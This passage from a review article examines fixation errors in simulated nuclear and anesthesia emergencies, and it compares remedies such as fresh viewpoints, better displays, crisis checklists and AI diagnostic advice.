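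Wrong first diagnoses are evidently common in some emergencies. Aviation Week also describes an analysis by Boeing engineers of 69 rejected takeoffs. The crews had misinterpreted the cause in just over half of them. The cases came from an NTSB study of aircraft that ran off the end of the runway, so the proportion may be lower among takeoffs that crews rejected safely. The mistakes may not have been fixation errors, because a crew with seconds to stop an aircraft has almost no opportunity to revise its diagnosis.

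## How often do control-room and anesthesia crews fixate in simulators, and who recovers?

A skeptic could object that "fixation" is only a label investigators give a mistake once they know how it turned out. Investigators mostly study wrong diagnoses that ended badly, and they already know which cues pointed to the right answer. The skeptic might accept that the crews at Three Mile Island and Kegworth were wrong for a long time but see no evidence that they made a special kind of error.

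In the simulator studies discussed here, the share of people or crews who fixated ranges from about a tenth to nearly two-thirds, depending on the event and on what the researchers counted. The studies agree more about who recovers. People who gather more evidence and finish the tests they start tend to recover, as do crews who hear from someone with a different view of the problem.

### What a simulator can settle

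In a simulator, researchers choose the fault, so they don't have to reconstruct it afterwards. Every crew faces the same event, and researchers count the crews that solve it quickly as well as those that fail, which avoids the problem of studying only disasters.

But someone still has to judge which cue should have made a crew revise its diagnosis, and hindsight can bias the people who designed the event too, because they know the answer. Warning people about this bias does little to prevent it, but Woods and colleagues report that asking them to explain how other outcomes could have happened can help.

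Crews can depart from written procedures for good reasons, so the procedures are not a neutral standard for judging errors. Woods and colleagues describe a simulated flight in which the researchers had left a fuel tank short of fuel and its gauge out of order. They expected crews to manage the fuel in the standard way, which would lead to the loss of an engine and then to hydraulic trouble. One flight engineer knew that the gauge was out and chose a non-standard fuel arrangement as a precaution. This was an error according to the procedures, but it prevented every problem the researchers had planned.

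De Keyser and Woods suggested a better standard in 1990, which they called the neutral observer criterion. It compares what a person did with what similar practitioners would have thought or done with the same information, without knowing how the event ended. A simulator study has this comparison built in. If nine crews out of ten notice a reading and change their minds, the tenth probably should have too. If only one crew in ten does so, the reading was probably a weaker cue than it seems in hindsight. The other nine were still wrong, but they behaved as most competent crews would, and the reason for their error probably lies more in the event than in the crews.

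### Nuclear crews who reasoned beyond their procedures

Nuclear operators follow detailed written procedures in an emergency. In principle, these can bring a plant to safety even if the crew has not identified the fault. *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies* (Roth, Mumaw and Lewis, 1994) examined whether crews still needed to work out what was happening. Up to 11 crews from each of two plants faced two emergencies, each in two versions, in the plants' training simulators. The researchers analyzed video recordings of 38 runs.

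In the first emergency, coolant leaked from the reactor into the residual heat removal system, which normally cools the reactor after a shutdown. The procedures did not fully cover this. In one version, crews were required to find and isolate the leak but had no instructions for doing so. In the other, a suitable procedure existed, but crews could not always reach it by following the prescribed path between procedures. Most crews still identified the leak, using plant diagrams and alarm printouts, and tried to isolate it. Some noticed that they were following the procedures in an unproductive loop and found another route.

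In the second emergency, the plant lost the feedwater that carries heat away from the reactor, and a relief valve on the pressurizer was also leaking. The crews' efforts to restore cooling lowered the coolant temperature, which explained some of their instrument readings and so masked the leak. To detect it, they had to realize that the temperature drop could not explain all of the readings. The procedures did not help with this, but most of the crews found the leak.

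In each version of the two emergencies, at least one crew had difficulty finding the source of the trouble and dealing with it. Roth and colleagues put this at about 10 percent of crews. These crews stand out by the neutral observer criterion, because most other crews managed with the same information. But the 10 percent is not a count of fixation errors, since a crew can also have difficulty because it never reaches a diagnosis. The researchers also observed that crews differed in how actively they looked for an explanation of unexpected findings and in whether they sought one that covered all the symptoms.

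The crews did worse on one decision than on the diagnosis. In one version of the second emergency, a note in the procedures allowed them to start a safety system early if conditions got worse. Starting it would have offset the effects of the leaking valve but might have delayed the return of normal cooling. Most crews did not realize they had this choice, and few weighed the two goals against each other. The majority let conditions worsen until the procedures gave clearer instructions. Since they had mostly understood the fault, this was reluctance to act without instructions, not a fixation error.

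### Two damaged steam generators

*Biased Decision Making in Realistic Extra-Procedural Nuclear Control Room Scenarios* (Andersen, Kozin and Maier, 2018) re-analyzed recordings of a harder test. In 2014, five crews of three to five licensed operators worked through two emergencies in a research simulator at Halden, Norway. Following the procedures was not enough in either emergency.

The first emergency began with a blast at a construction site near the plant. After 12 minutes, a small leak developed in steam generator 2. At 20 minutes, a tube in steam generator 3 also began to leak, and by 40 minutes it had ruptured completely. The crews had to cool the plant without opening the relief valves on either of these generators, since that would release radioactive material into the air.

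The large leak masked the small one. Operators know that a large leak can raise the readings of radiation detectors meant for other equipment nearby, an effect they call "shine", so they could reasonably attribute the radiation at generator 2 to the rupture in generator 3. The pressure in generator 2 was also stable for long periods, which seemed to confirm that it was sound.

Two of the five crews found out that both generators had leaks, but only one did so on its own initiative. Its members asked for information about generator 2, made sure they received it, and kept referring to the "steam generator or generators" in their meetings. The other crew had called a field operator, a colleague who checks equipment out in the plant, but had not opened the valves needed for a sample. The field operator later called back to say that both generators showed radiation, and the crew quickly changed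 its mind. But the researchers' staff were playing the field operator, so they had in effect given this crew a hint.

Two more crews opened the valves and asked for samples, then dropped the idea without following up. In the fifth crew, two members correctly suspected generator 2 and suggested several times that the crew test it, but the supervisor believed otherwise and the crew did not pursue it. The crew lacked a way to act on a member's suspicion when the supervisor disagreed.

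Some of the crews revised their diagnosis, but not far enough, because they kept assuming that only one generator was leaking. At first they thought it was generator 2 and that the readings at generator 3 were shine. Later they reversed this and blamed generator 3. An observer who only counted changes of mind would rate these crews as flexible, even though they held on to the key assumption.

The belief in a single leak fits the definition of a fixation error well. It was true for the first eight minutes after the small leak began, most crews kept it long afterwards, and a sample could have corrected it. Yet only one of the five crews overcame it unaided, so by the neutral observer criterion, keeping it was normal behavior in a very misleading event. Five crews are also too few to establish a rate, since two successes out of five are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about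 5 to 85 percent.

Andersen and colleagues attribute much of the crews' behavior to confirmation bias and suspect that the procedures made it worse. All the crews started trying to get samples, but all except one gave up after entering the emergency procedures, which did not require a diagnosis. The explanation is plausible, but the crews also became much busier at that point. They had also trained for a plant in another country, so they may have relied on habits better suited to that plant.

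The researchers call their analysis exploratory, and hindsight could have affected it, because they already knew how an expert had scored the crews when they looked for reasons why some had done well. The second emergency is a useful check because the ranking changed. The crew that had found both leaks by itself averaged 4.7 out of 5 in the first emergency but scored only 2.5 in the second. It again searched actively for the leaks, but it repeated one procedure while working through another, and the extra workload may have hurt its performance. The best crew in the second emergency, with a score of 4.0, had missed the second damaged generator in the first.

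### Which errors do crews catch themselves?

The crew that changed its mind after a phone call fits the pattern in a 1987 review of several studies of simulated and actual nuclear emergencies. Woods and colleagues cite the review, which found that most corrections of wrong assessments came from crew members with a fresh viewpoint rather than from the people who had made the assessments.

People are better at catching errors in carrying out a plan than errors in the plan itself. Someone who presses the wrong button by accident usually sees that the result is not what they intended, but if they press the button they meant to for the wrong reason, they get the result they expected. Alexander (1998), in *Error Types and Related Error Detection Processes in the Aviation Domain*, found a similar difference in pilots' incident reports. The reports contained few slips (intended actions carried out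 wrongly), apparently because pilots noticed and corrected them before they became worth reporting. Air traffic controllers usually had to step in when a pilot had formed a wrong intention or forgotten to do something.

These reports somewhat overstate the difference. Errors that pilots caught early never reached the database, and pilots may be more likely to report an error that a controller has already noticed. Many of the wrong intentions also came from misunderstandings about what the controller had cleared the flight to do. A controller can correct such a misunderstanding because they know what the clearance was, even if they are no more open-minded than the pilot. Some newcomers to a control room may also help because they have information the crew lacks. The field operator in the Halden simulator had a reading that the crew did not, so that case does not show whether a newcomer with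 the same evidence would have reached a different conclusion.

### Anesthesia on a screen and in a simulated operating room

In *Anesthesiologists' management of simulated critical incidents* (Schwid and O'Donnell, 1992), 19 of 30 participants made a fixation error, which the researchers defined as failing to revise a plan despite inconsistent cues. This 63% rate is widely quoted. The participants were ten residents (doctors in specialist training), ten faculty anesthesiologists and ten anesthesiologists in private practice. They treated simulated patients on a personal computer, using a program that displayed the patient, the monitors and a choice of treatments.

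Experience helped with some problems. All the experienced anesthesiologists recognized when the breathing tube was in the esophagus instead of the windpipe, while two residents misread the absence of carbon dioxide in the patient's breath. But even people with years of practice made serious errors. Only 40 percent of participants correctly diagnosed anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction. Just 27 percent adequately treated a shortage of blood to the heart muscle, and 30 percent handled a cardiac arrest according to the guidelines.

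The participants who gathered more information about the patient with anaphylaxis were more likely to diagnose it and made fewer treatment errors. This suggests that a broad search protects against fixation, but suspecting anaphylaxis could also lead to a broader search, because it gives an anesthesiologist a reason to look for further signs and an idea of which ones to check.

The figure of 63 percent may also be higher than the rate of fixation per emergency, because each participant treated several. If, for illustration, everyone faced four emergencies and had the same chance of fixating in each, independently of the others, a chance of only 22 percent per emergency would be enough for 63 percent of participants to fixate at least once.

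Crane, Brouwers and colleagues (2017), in *Positive affect is associated with reduced fixation in a realistic medical simulation*, examined whether mood affects fixation. Twelve practicing anesthetists treated a simulated patient who deteriorated rapidly and needed a surgical cricothyroidotomy, an opening cut into the airway through the front of the neck. Independent raters judged how fixated each anesthetist was. Those who reported more frequent positive emotions tended to be less fixated, noticed the fall in the patient's oxygen sooner and operated sooner. Negative emotions made no clear difference.

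The anesthetists rated their mood during the simulation after it ended, so those who had done well may have remembered feeling better. They rated their mood for the three preceding days before the simulation began, so their performance could not have affected those ratings. But the correlations come from 12 people, and a few unusual participants could produce or hide such a pattern. People in a good mood may also have other advantages, such as better sleep or more confidence in their skills.

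### Jumping between diagnoses

Doctors can also fail by changing their minds too readily. When Rudolph tested a large group of anesthesia residents on one difficult case, more of them failed this way than by fixating. The study began as Rudolph's 2003 dissertation, *Into the big muddy and out again*, and *The Dynamics of Diagnosing* (Morrison, Rudolph and Carroll, 2008) reports its main results.

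The 39 residents worked in a fully equipped and staffed operating room with a computer-controlled mannequin as the patient. Each took over the anesthesia of a 29-year-old woman who urgently needed her appendix out. Soon her blood oxygen began to fall because mucus had partly blocked her breathing tube. Enough air passed through to make a blockage seem unlikely, but not enough to keep her alive. Other possible explanations were an asthma attack, a collapsed lung or too little muscle relaxant, but some of the evidence contradicted each of these, and treating them brought no lasting improvement.

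Nine of the 39 residents correctly diagnosed the blocked tube, and seven solved the breathing problem. Rudolph sorted all the residents into four groups by how they approached the problem.

| Average per resident | Stalled | Fixated | Jumping between diagnoses | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of residents | 2 | 11 | 17 | 9 |
| Number who solved the problem | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Different diagnoses considered | 1.5 | 3.8 | 6.1 | 5.0 |
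| Times they considered their favorite diagnosis | 3.0 | 10.0 | 5.4 | 5.9 |
| Different treatment steps for a diagnosis | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 3.6 |

The two stalled residents barely formed a diagnosis or acted. The 11 fixated residents quickly settled on a plausible but wrong diagnosis and kept returning to it, even though they had thought of nearly four diagnoses on average. They tended to repeat the same treatment step instead of moving on to the next, which might have ruled out their diagnosis.

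The largest group, 17 residents, came up with many plausible diagnoses but did not test any of them thoroughly. Rudolph called this "diagnostic vagabonding", after a similar pattern that the psychologist Dietrich Dörner had observed in people making public policy. These residents considered more diagnoses than the successful, adaptive residents did. The main difference was that the adaptive residents carried out more than twice as many steps of the standard treatment for each diagnosis, and many of these steps also served as tests. For example, a doctor who suspects a blocked breathing tube can try to pass something down it.

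Part of this contrast exists because Rudolph sorted the residents by how they behaved. The adaptive group's success is more informative, provided that knowing who had succeeded did not influence the sorting. The residents who failed don't seem to have known less medicine. Rudolph attributes their failures to limits in reflection, communication, and the ability to notice and correct their own errors as they worked.

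The boundary between the two main failures is also less clear than the table suggests. Jumping from one wrong idea to another is typical of the "everything but that" pattern, so De Keyser and Woods might have called some of the 17 residents who did this fixated. Under Rudolph's definition, 28 percent of the 39 residents fixated. If all 17 fitted the "everything but that" pattern and were counted too, the figure would be 72 percent.

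### How confidence can feed on itself

Rudolph, Morrison and Carroll then built a computer model to explain how the same way of reasoning could lead to fixation in one doctor, vagabonding in another and success in a third. They published it in 2009 in *The dynamics of action-oriented problem solving*, and the 2008 paper describes how it works:

1. The simulated doctor starts with a leading diagnosis and is moderately confident in it, at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.
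2. The doctor works through the treatment steps for that diagnosis. Each step takes time and produces new cues. These support the diagnosis if it is right and count against it if it is wrong.
3. The doctor's confidence moves toward what the new cues seem to indicate. But the more confident the doctor is, the less weight the cues receive.
4. Meanwhile an alternative diagnosis slowly becomes more plausible. This happens more slowly while confidence in the leading one is high.
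5. If the alternative overtakes the leading diagnosis, the doctor switches to it and starts again with the first treatment step. Another alternative then begins to develop.

The third step contains a feedback loop. Confidence reduces the weight of contrary cues, which allows confidence to rise further. Which pattern appears depends on how strongly confidence affects that weight.

A simplified calculation with invented numbers illustrates the loop. Two doctors start out 50 percent confident in the same wrong diagnosis. The contrary evidence grows from 20 percent of its full strength after the first step to 100 percent after the fifth. At each step, each doctor multiplies the evidence's strength by a weight, subtracts the result from 100 percent, and moves their confidence halfway to that figure. The first doctor's weight is 1 minus their current confidence. The second doctor's is 1 minus a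 quarter of their current confidence, so they remain more open to the evidence.

| Step | Strength of contrary evidence | First doctor's confidence | Second doctor's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none yet | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 20% | 70% | 66% |
| 2 | 40% | 79% | 66% |
| 3 | 60% | 83% | 58% |
| 4 | 80% | 85% | 45% |
| 5 | 100% | 85% | 28% |

For example, in step one the first doctor gives the evidence a weight of 0.5. Evidence at 20 percent strength then lowers the estimate from 100 to 90 percent, and confidence rises from 50 to 70 percent, halfway to the new estimate. Both doctors become more confident at first because little evidence has arrived. The second doctor's confidence then falls, making it easier to consider an alternative. By the time the evidence is strong, the first doctor is too confident to give it much weight.

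Timing matters as well as attitude. The contrary evidence had less effect because it arrived gradually. If it had arrived at full strength in the first step, the first doctor's confidence would have stayed at 50 percent, and an alternative could have overtaken the diagnosis much more easily.

Morrison and colleagues ran their model for 25 simulated minutes on a case where only the fourth diagnosis considered was right. With a moderately strong loop, the simulated doctor rejected the first three diagnoses in turn and kept the fourth. With a strong loop, the doctor stayed with the first diagnosis throughout. With a weak loop, the doctor rejected the wrong diagnoses even faster but also rejected the right one, because an alternative became more plausible before the treatment steps had produced enough support for the right diagnosis.

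Some resistance to contrary evidence can therefore be useful, because it gives a doctor time to test a diagnosis properly. Working faster can also help. When the researchers left the loop weak but shortened each treatment step, the doctor kept the right diagnosis. The faster new alternatives came to mind, the faster the doctor had to act to avoid jumping between them. Morrison and colleagues warn that training people to avoid fixation might push some into vagabonding.

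The model shows that these explanations are possible, but not that they are true of the residents. The researchers built it to reproduce the patterns Rudolph had observed, so its success is weak evidence. They acknowledge that it can also produce fixation if new diagnoses come to mind more slowly. This matters because a doctor who discounts evidence may need different help from one who can't think of an alternative. A better test would track residents' confidence minute by minute and compare it with the model's predictions.

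### Why there is no single rate of fixation

It is tempting to average these results, but they do not measure the same thing.

| Study | Who took part | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roth and colleagues | Nuclear crews, 38 runs | Crews with difficulty finding and dealing with the source | About 10% |
| Andersen and colleagues | 5 nuclear crews | Crews that did not recognize the second damaged generator | 60% |
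| Schwid and O'Donnell | 30 anesthesiologists | People who made a fixation error | 63% |
| Rudolph | 39 anesthesia residents | People who stuck to one wrong diagnosis | 28% |

An average of the four percentages would depend mostly on which studies happened to be available, because the studies measured different things. Some figures are for individuals and others are for crews, whose members can correct one another. Schwid and O'Donnell's participants had several opportunities to fixate, while Rudolph's residents had one. Roth and colleagues counted crews that had difficulty for any reason, not just fixation.

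The events also differed in difficulty, because the researchers chose them for different purposes. Andersen and colleagues used an emergency in which one fault hid another and the procedures were inadequate. Rudolph chose a problem with several attractive wrong answers. Such events are useful for studying how people go wrong, but they are probably much rarer at work than in research. Nobody appears to have the real figures, but as an invented example, if such events made up one emergency in 50, and 60 percent of crews fixated in them but only 5 percent in the other 49, the overall rate would be about 6 percent.

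People may also behave differently in a simulator. They expect something to go wrong, which could make them quicker to suspect an unusual fault but also to jump between diagnoses. They also can't always use their normal sources of information. For example, an anesthesiologist using a simulator on a personal computer can't touch the patient or ask a colleague to take a look.

Records of real cases cannot supply the missing rate. Researchers reviewed 266 US malpractice claims from 2002 to 2013 for death or brain damage under anesthesia, mostly from surgery. They judged that the anesthesiologist's errors of situation awareness had contributed to 198 of the claims, or 74 percent. Such errors include failing to notice relevant information, understand it or anticipate what would happen next. Schulz, Krautheim and colleagues (2016), in *Situation awareness errors in anesthesia and critical care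 in 200 cases*, found such errors in 81.5 percent of reports to a German critical incident reporting system.

These percentages are high partly because the category is broad. In the American claims, the most common error was failing to perceive information, which occurred in 42 percent of the 198 cases. Someone can make this error by never looking at a monitor, without being fixated on any diagnosis. Failures of understanding, at 29 percent, are closer to fixation, but they also include people who misunderstood a problem briefly or lacked the knowledge to recognize it.

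The reviewers of the claims also knew that each patient had died or suffered brain damage, and they saw none of the operations in which an anesthesiologist made the same error and recovered from it, so the skeptic's objection fully applies to these records. The records offer the simulator studies more limited support by suggesting that misunderstanding a patient's condition is a serious problem in real operating rooms, not only in scenarios that researchers designed to mislead.

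## What helps a crew give up a wrong diagnosis?

The most promising remedy is to bring in someone with a fresh viewpoint, but the evidence comes from observing crews, and nobody seems to have tested the remedy in a controlled trial. A good trial supports crisis checklists, but the researchers counted missed steps and did not measure whether crews gave up a wrong diagnosis. In experiments, AI advice has helped doctors correct wrong diagnoses but has also led some to abandon right ones.

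Most remedies aim to prevent fixation errors, and they may do little for a crew that is already fixated. Machteld van der Vlugt and Peter Wieringa complained of this in a short paper in *21st European Annual Conference on Human Decision Making and Control* (ed. Chris Johnson, 2002). Training prepares crews for situations where people tend to fixate, and alarms draw attention to a problem in the plant. But De Keyser and Woods had observed that fixated operators rejected advice and low alarm signals.

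Van der Vlugt and Wieringa suggested borrowing from the psychologist Paul Watzlawick's theory of communication. An observer who wants to help should assume that the operator's behavior makes sense from the operator's point of view, find out why, and make the operator aware of its effects. At Three Mile Island, asking "How do we know the valve is shut?" might have worked better than announcing that it was open, because the answer would have been a light on a panel. They had not tested the idea, and they pointed out that Watzlawick's methods take days, weeks or even years, whereas an operator may have only minutes.

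### A newcomer, and what to tell them

A newcomer has not watched the misleading early cues arrive, so no explanation seems more natural than the rest. In the 1987 review of nuclear emergencies that Woods and colleagues rely on, people with a fresh viewpoint made most of the corrections. Mehler's arrival at Three Mile Island may be another example.

Observations like these probably overstate the benefit of a fresh viewpoint, because investigators are likely to remember the newcomer who solved the problem and overlook those who accepted the crew's explanation. Someone arriving fresh can also miss the problem, as when the captain of Air France 447 returned to the cockpit and did not recognize the stall.

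A newcomer who first hears the crew's diagnosis may soon become biased towards it. In *On Reducing Fixation Errors* (2019), Ortega and Nasrullah therefore recommend getting a second opinion without passing on the previous conclusion. They describe a healthy man who died during preparation for oral surgery. His breathing tube may have kinked, but the team blamed a spasm of the airways and considered nothing else.

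One experiment gives some reassurance about briefings. In *The impact of the framing effect on performance*, researchers randomly gave doctors differently framed handovers before a simulated anesthetic emergency. The framing made no difference to how long the doctors took to reach the correct diagnosis. A small study could easily miss a small difference, so withholding the diagnosis still seems sensible when doing so does no harm. But a newcomer needs to know what has happened, and the Air France captain did not know. A crew could describe the readings and when they changed, and save its own explanation until the newcomer has offered one.

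Calling early gives the newcomer more time to help. By the time Mehler had the block valve closed, the top of the core was already uncovered. But a crew that thinks everything is fine will not call anyone. A rule could avoid this by requiring a call whatever the crew believes, for example whenever pressure has not recovered within five minutes. Ortega and Nasrullah present no trial of early calls or second opinions.

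### Critics and separate assessments

Woods and colleagues also suggest that it could help "in principle" to appoint a critic, often called a devil's advocate, or to have some team members assess the situation separately.

An assigned critic must look for contrary evidence, which other crew members may be too busy or too polite to raise. Much of the research on devil's advocates concerns groups making strategic decisions. *Amplifying Minority Voices* (2025), which presents an AI system that plays this role in group decisions, cites experiments that compared assigned critics with sincere dissenters and with groups seeking consensus. Groups making strategic decisions can usually adjourn to think about an objection, but a crew has to keep the process running.

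Colleagues may also discount a critic who they know would object to anything. Even sincere disagreement is not always enough. Two members of one Halden crew voiced the right suspicion, but their supervisor disagreed and nobody tested it. A critic who could order a test, such as a water sample, would probably be more useful than one who could only object.

Separate assessments are meant to stop one person's mistake from spreading. Suppose an event misleads each operator 60 percent of the time. If two operators make their mistakes independently, both will be wrong only 36 percent of the time, and otherwise they will disagree or both be right. But a garden-path problem misleads both operators through the same strong cues, so their mistakes are unlikely to be independent. If they were always wrong together, both would be wrong 60 percent of the time and the second assessment would add nothing.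 A second assessment would help more if the second person used different instruments.

### Displays that make the process easier to see

Operators may keep a wrong diagnosis because the display does not show whether their actions are working. Woods and colleagues report that poor feedback about whether goals are being met often contributes to fixation. The remedy is to show the result that matters as well as the command. On the infusion device, the display would have needed to show how much drug was leaving the bag.

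A NASA test suggests how much redesigned displays can help, although the redesign changed much more than feedback about goals. Hayashi, Ravinder and colleagues (2009) describe the test in *Evaluating Fault Management Operations Concepts for Next-Generation Spacecraft*, as background to their own experiment. Crews from the astronaut office dealt with malfunctions in a shuttle simulator, first with the existing displays and several months later with the redesigned ones. In the busiest scenarios, which had several independent malfunctions close together, crews failed to recognize 30 percent of the malfunctions with the old displays and 10 percent with the new. The average time for the slowest quarter of diagnoses fell from two minutes to 76 seconds. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, because the crews used the new displays second. Crews can also fail to recognize a malfunction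 for reasons other than fixation.

Ecological displays take the idea further by showing the physical constraints a process must obey. A conventional control-room display is a diagram of pumps, pipes and valves with readings beside them. An ecological display might show the balance between water entering and leaving part of the plant. A leak would then appear as a mismatch, even if automatic pumps were keeping the level normal.

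*Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design* (Lau, Jamieson and colleagues, 2008) tested such displays with six licensed crews in a realistic nuclear simulator at Halden. The displays covered only the turbine side of the plant, so the researchers scored only the turbine operators. Each crew worked through six scenarios using three kinds of display: a computerized version of the plant's original panels, an improved version with some graphics and trends, and the ecological displays. Plant procedures could resolve only three of the scenarios. An expert scored the operators on how closely they followed solutions that specialists had written in advance.

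The ecological displays had a marked advantage only for monitoring the plant before the first alarm in events the procedures did not anticipate. They made little difference in anticipated events, or in either kind of event once the alarms had started. The size of the advantage is uncertain because the researchers had adjusted the scores for workload and each average was based on only six scores.

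This result is useful but somewhat disappointing as a remedy for fixation. Lau and colleagues had expected the displays to help most with problem solving in unanticipated events, and much of that work comes after the first alarm. An operator who notices a fault sooner may avoid a wrong diagnosis, but the experiment offers no evidence that the displays help someone who has already made one.

A computer could also interrupt the display that is holding the operator's attention, blanking it for a few seconds and showing the neglected reading in its place. Dehais and colleagues call such measures cognitive countermeasures. They should work best for people who have not noticed a cue, like the crew of Eastern Air Lines Flight 401. They would probably have helped less at Three Mile Island, where the crew had seen the hot drain pipe and explained it away. The computer also has to identify which reading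 matters, which may require it to diagnose the fault. A badly timed interruption could hide something the operator needs.

### Checklists, training and warnings

With a crisis checklist, people don't have to remember every step under stress. In *Simulation-based trial of surgical-crisis checklists* (2013), a group led by the surgeon Atul Gawande tested such checklists on operating-room teams from three hospitals in simulated crises such as cardiac arrest and massive bleeding. Each team had checklists for a randomly chosen half of its scenarios and worked from memory in the others. According to *Surgical checklists improve safety in OR crises*, from Becker's ASC, 17 teams went through 106 scenarios and missed 6 percent of the steps with checklists and 23 percent without.

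The checklists prevented about three-quarters of the omissions, which is a large effect. But a team can complete every step of the wrong checklist. A checklist could help end a fixation if it made the team test other causes, since Rudolph's successful residents carried out more steps for each diagnosis. It could also make the fixation worse, as the emergency procedures may have done when most of the Halden crews gave up on getting water samples.

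Neelam Naikar and Alyson Saunders, in the same conference volume as van der Vlugt and Wieringa, argue that simulator training, which usually aims to prevent errors, should also let crews practice recovering from them. They describe a flying instructor who deliberately enters the wrong weapons mode to see whether the pilot notices. If the pilot doesn't, the instructor normally points it out. Naikar and Saunders would leave the error in place so that the pilot learns what its consequences look like and how to deal with them. They call their first applications encouraging but report no trial.

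General experience in simulators may not be enough. In *Immersive high fidelity simulation of critically ill patients to study cognitive errors*, two assessors reviewed simulated emergencies that doctors had managed in their first year after graduation. They found anchoring in 75.7 percent of them and premature closure in 78.6 percent. The odds of these errors did not change over the year, although the doctors' teamwork and leadership did. The study did not test training designed to reduce fixation and had no untrained comparison group, but it suggests that improving teamwork will not automatically improve diagnosis.

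Ortega and Nasrullah consider awareness of fixation the most important remedy. They advise doctors to rule out the worst case, accept that their first assumption may be wrong, and blame a faulty reading only as a last resort. The advice is reasonable, but an anesthetist who investigated every odd reading before suspecting the sensor would spend a lot of time on false alarms. The advice could also lead some people to jump between diagnoses, as Morrison and colleagues warned.

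Fioratou, Flin and Glavin (2010) applied experiments on situation awareness to anesthesia in *No simple fix for fixation errors*. Ortega and Nasrullah conclude from it that experience and knowledge can work against a practitioner. This is the main reason to doubt that a warning will be enough. A warning does not identify which case is the exception to what experienced people know, and being fixated feels much the same as being correctly confident.

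### Can a machine's diagnosis free people from their own?

Automated diagnosis can help even when nobody is fixated, by leaving operators more time for other faults. Hayashi and colleagues had eight trained participants deal with malfunctions during simulated spacecraft launches. Sometimes participants diagnosed the fault from a list of messages and found the right checklist themselves, and sometimes the computer did both. Automated diagnosis saved about 19 seconds. Opening the checklist automatically saved another 20, though it needed far less software.

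The participants also watched their flight display for color changes. With more help from the computer, they checked this display more often and missed fewer changes. Automation may therefore reduce cognitive lock-up as well as speed up diagnosis. But the time savings don't show what operators would do if the computer's diagnosis were wrong.

Medical experiments come closer to testing whether a machine can change someone's mind. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 doctors written cases to diagnose. One group saw an AI system's assessment before giving their own. The other group answered first, using conventional resources, and then saw the AI's assessment. In both groups the system also compared the two assessments and criticized each diagnosis. Doctors scored 75 percent with conventional resources alone, 82 percent with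 AI as a second opinion and 85 percent with AI as a first opinion. The difference between the two AI groups was not statistically significant.

The second-opinion group is more relevant here because these doctors had already committed to a diagnosis. After they saw the AI's assessment, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps improved in 36 percent of cases and got worse in 8 percent. The comparison and criticism may have helped, since an earlier trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), found no significant benefit from giving doctors an ordinary language model, even though the model alone did much better than the doctors. But these were written cases, with no patient getting worse while the doctor considered the advice.

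An AI system that has seen the doctor's diagnosis no longer provides a fresh view. In a sample of 58 cases, Everett and colleagues found that the AI's supposedly independent assessment included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 48 percent of cases when the doctor had gone first, but in only 3 percent when the AI had.

In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested 21 versions of eight AI models on 61 published cases, giving them a doctor's list of possible diagnoses that left out the correct one. On average, this made the models 5.4 percentage points less likely to include the correct diagnosis. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o, an older model, and close to zero for Gemini 3 Pro. The three models that were also tested with a statement that the doctor was uncertain recovered accuracy. A simpler precaution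 is to get the machine's assessment before telling it what the crew thinks.

An AI system that isn't given the crew's diagnosis may still make the same mistake. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had 13 doctors conduct 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In some of them, an AI system listened and displayed suggestions during the conversation. Doctors could list up to three diagnoses, and they included the correct one in 62.3 percent of consultations without the system and 74.6 percent with it.

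When the system's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis in 55.8 percent of consultations. Doctors who could not see it still did so in 38.8 percent. The difference was not statistically significant, so it is unclear how far the display misled anyone. The second figure matters for another reason. It means that the same cases often misled the doctor and the machine in the same way, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems. (One of the researchers works for the company that makes the system.)

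### How a machine can supply the wrong diagnosis

Wrong advice can badly mislead people who see it before forming their own view. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they were told came from an AI. The suggestions were correct for the first ten mammograms, which built up trust, and wrong for 12 of the other 40. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82 to 46 percent.

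People who make their own assessment first seem less vulnerable. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment on AI advice in pathology, found a 7 percent rate of wrong advice overturning a correct first assessment. The two experiments used different tasks and measures, so the difference between their results does not show how much assessing first matters.

Time pressure complicates the choice of whether a machine should advise a crew before or after they make their own diagnosis. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reviews two experiments with non-experts. When the AI's prediction came first, people with less time were less likely to abandon it if it was wrong. When it came after they had made an initial decision, those with less time were less likely to accept it. People in a hurry seem to stay with the first diagnosis they meet, so advice that comes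 second may have little effect on a crew that is short of time.

Mastrianni and colleagues then had 35 doctors and other trauma specialists make timed decisions about 12 simulated patients. They were more likely to be right when the system summarized the information and added a recommendation at the end than when they had no support, even though some recommendations were wrong. The summary alone was not significantly better than no support, but it was also not significantly different from the summary with a recommendation.

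People can also give a machine too little weight. At the *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, Pranav Rajpurkar described an experiment in which 227 radiologists gained no accuracy on average from an AI model that outperformed most of them, because they relied on its output too little. A fixated crew might also discount a correct machine, as it would any other adviser who disagrees.

There is less evidence from control rooms. In *Managing the unexpected* (2025), researchers divided 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, into four groups with different levels of support in a simulated formaldehyde plant, and only one group had AI support. Even a clear benefit in that setting would need confirming with experienced operators, who have firmer expectations about their plant.

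### Which remedies have the best evidence?

The ranking below considers both the quality of the trial and whether the researchers measured anything close to giving up a wrong diagnosis. Crisis checklists would be near the top if only trial quality counted.

| Rank | Remedy | Best evidence | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI advice after one's own assessment | Randomized trial with 70 doctors | Decisions that got better or worse after the advice |
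| 2 | Fresh viewpoint | Review of simulated and actual nuclear emergencies | Who corrected wrong assessments |
| 3 | Crisis checklists | Randomized simulator trial with 17 teams | Missed steps |
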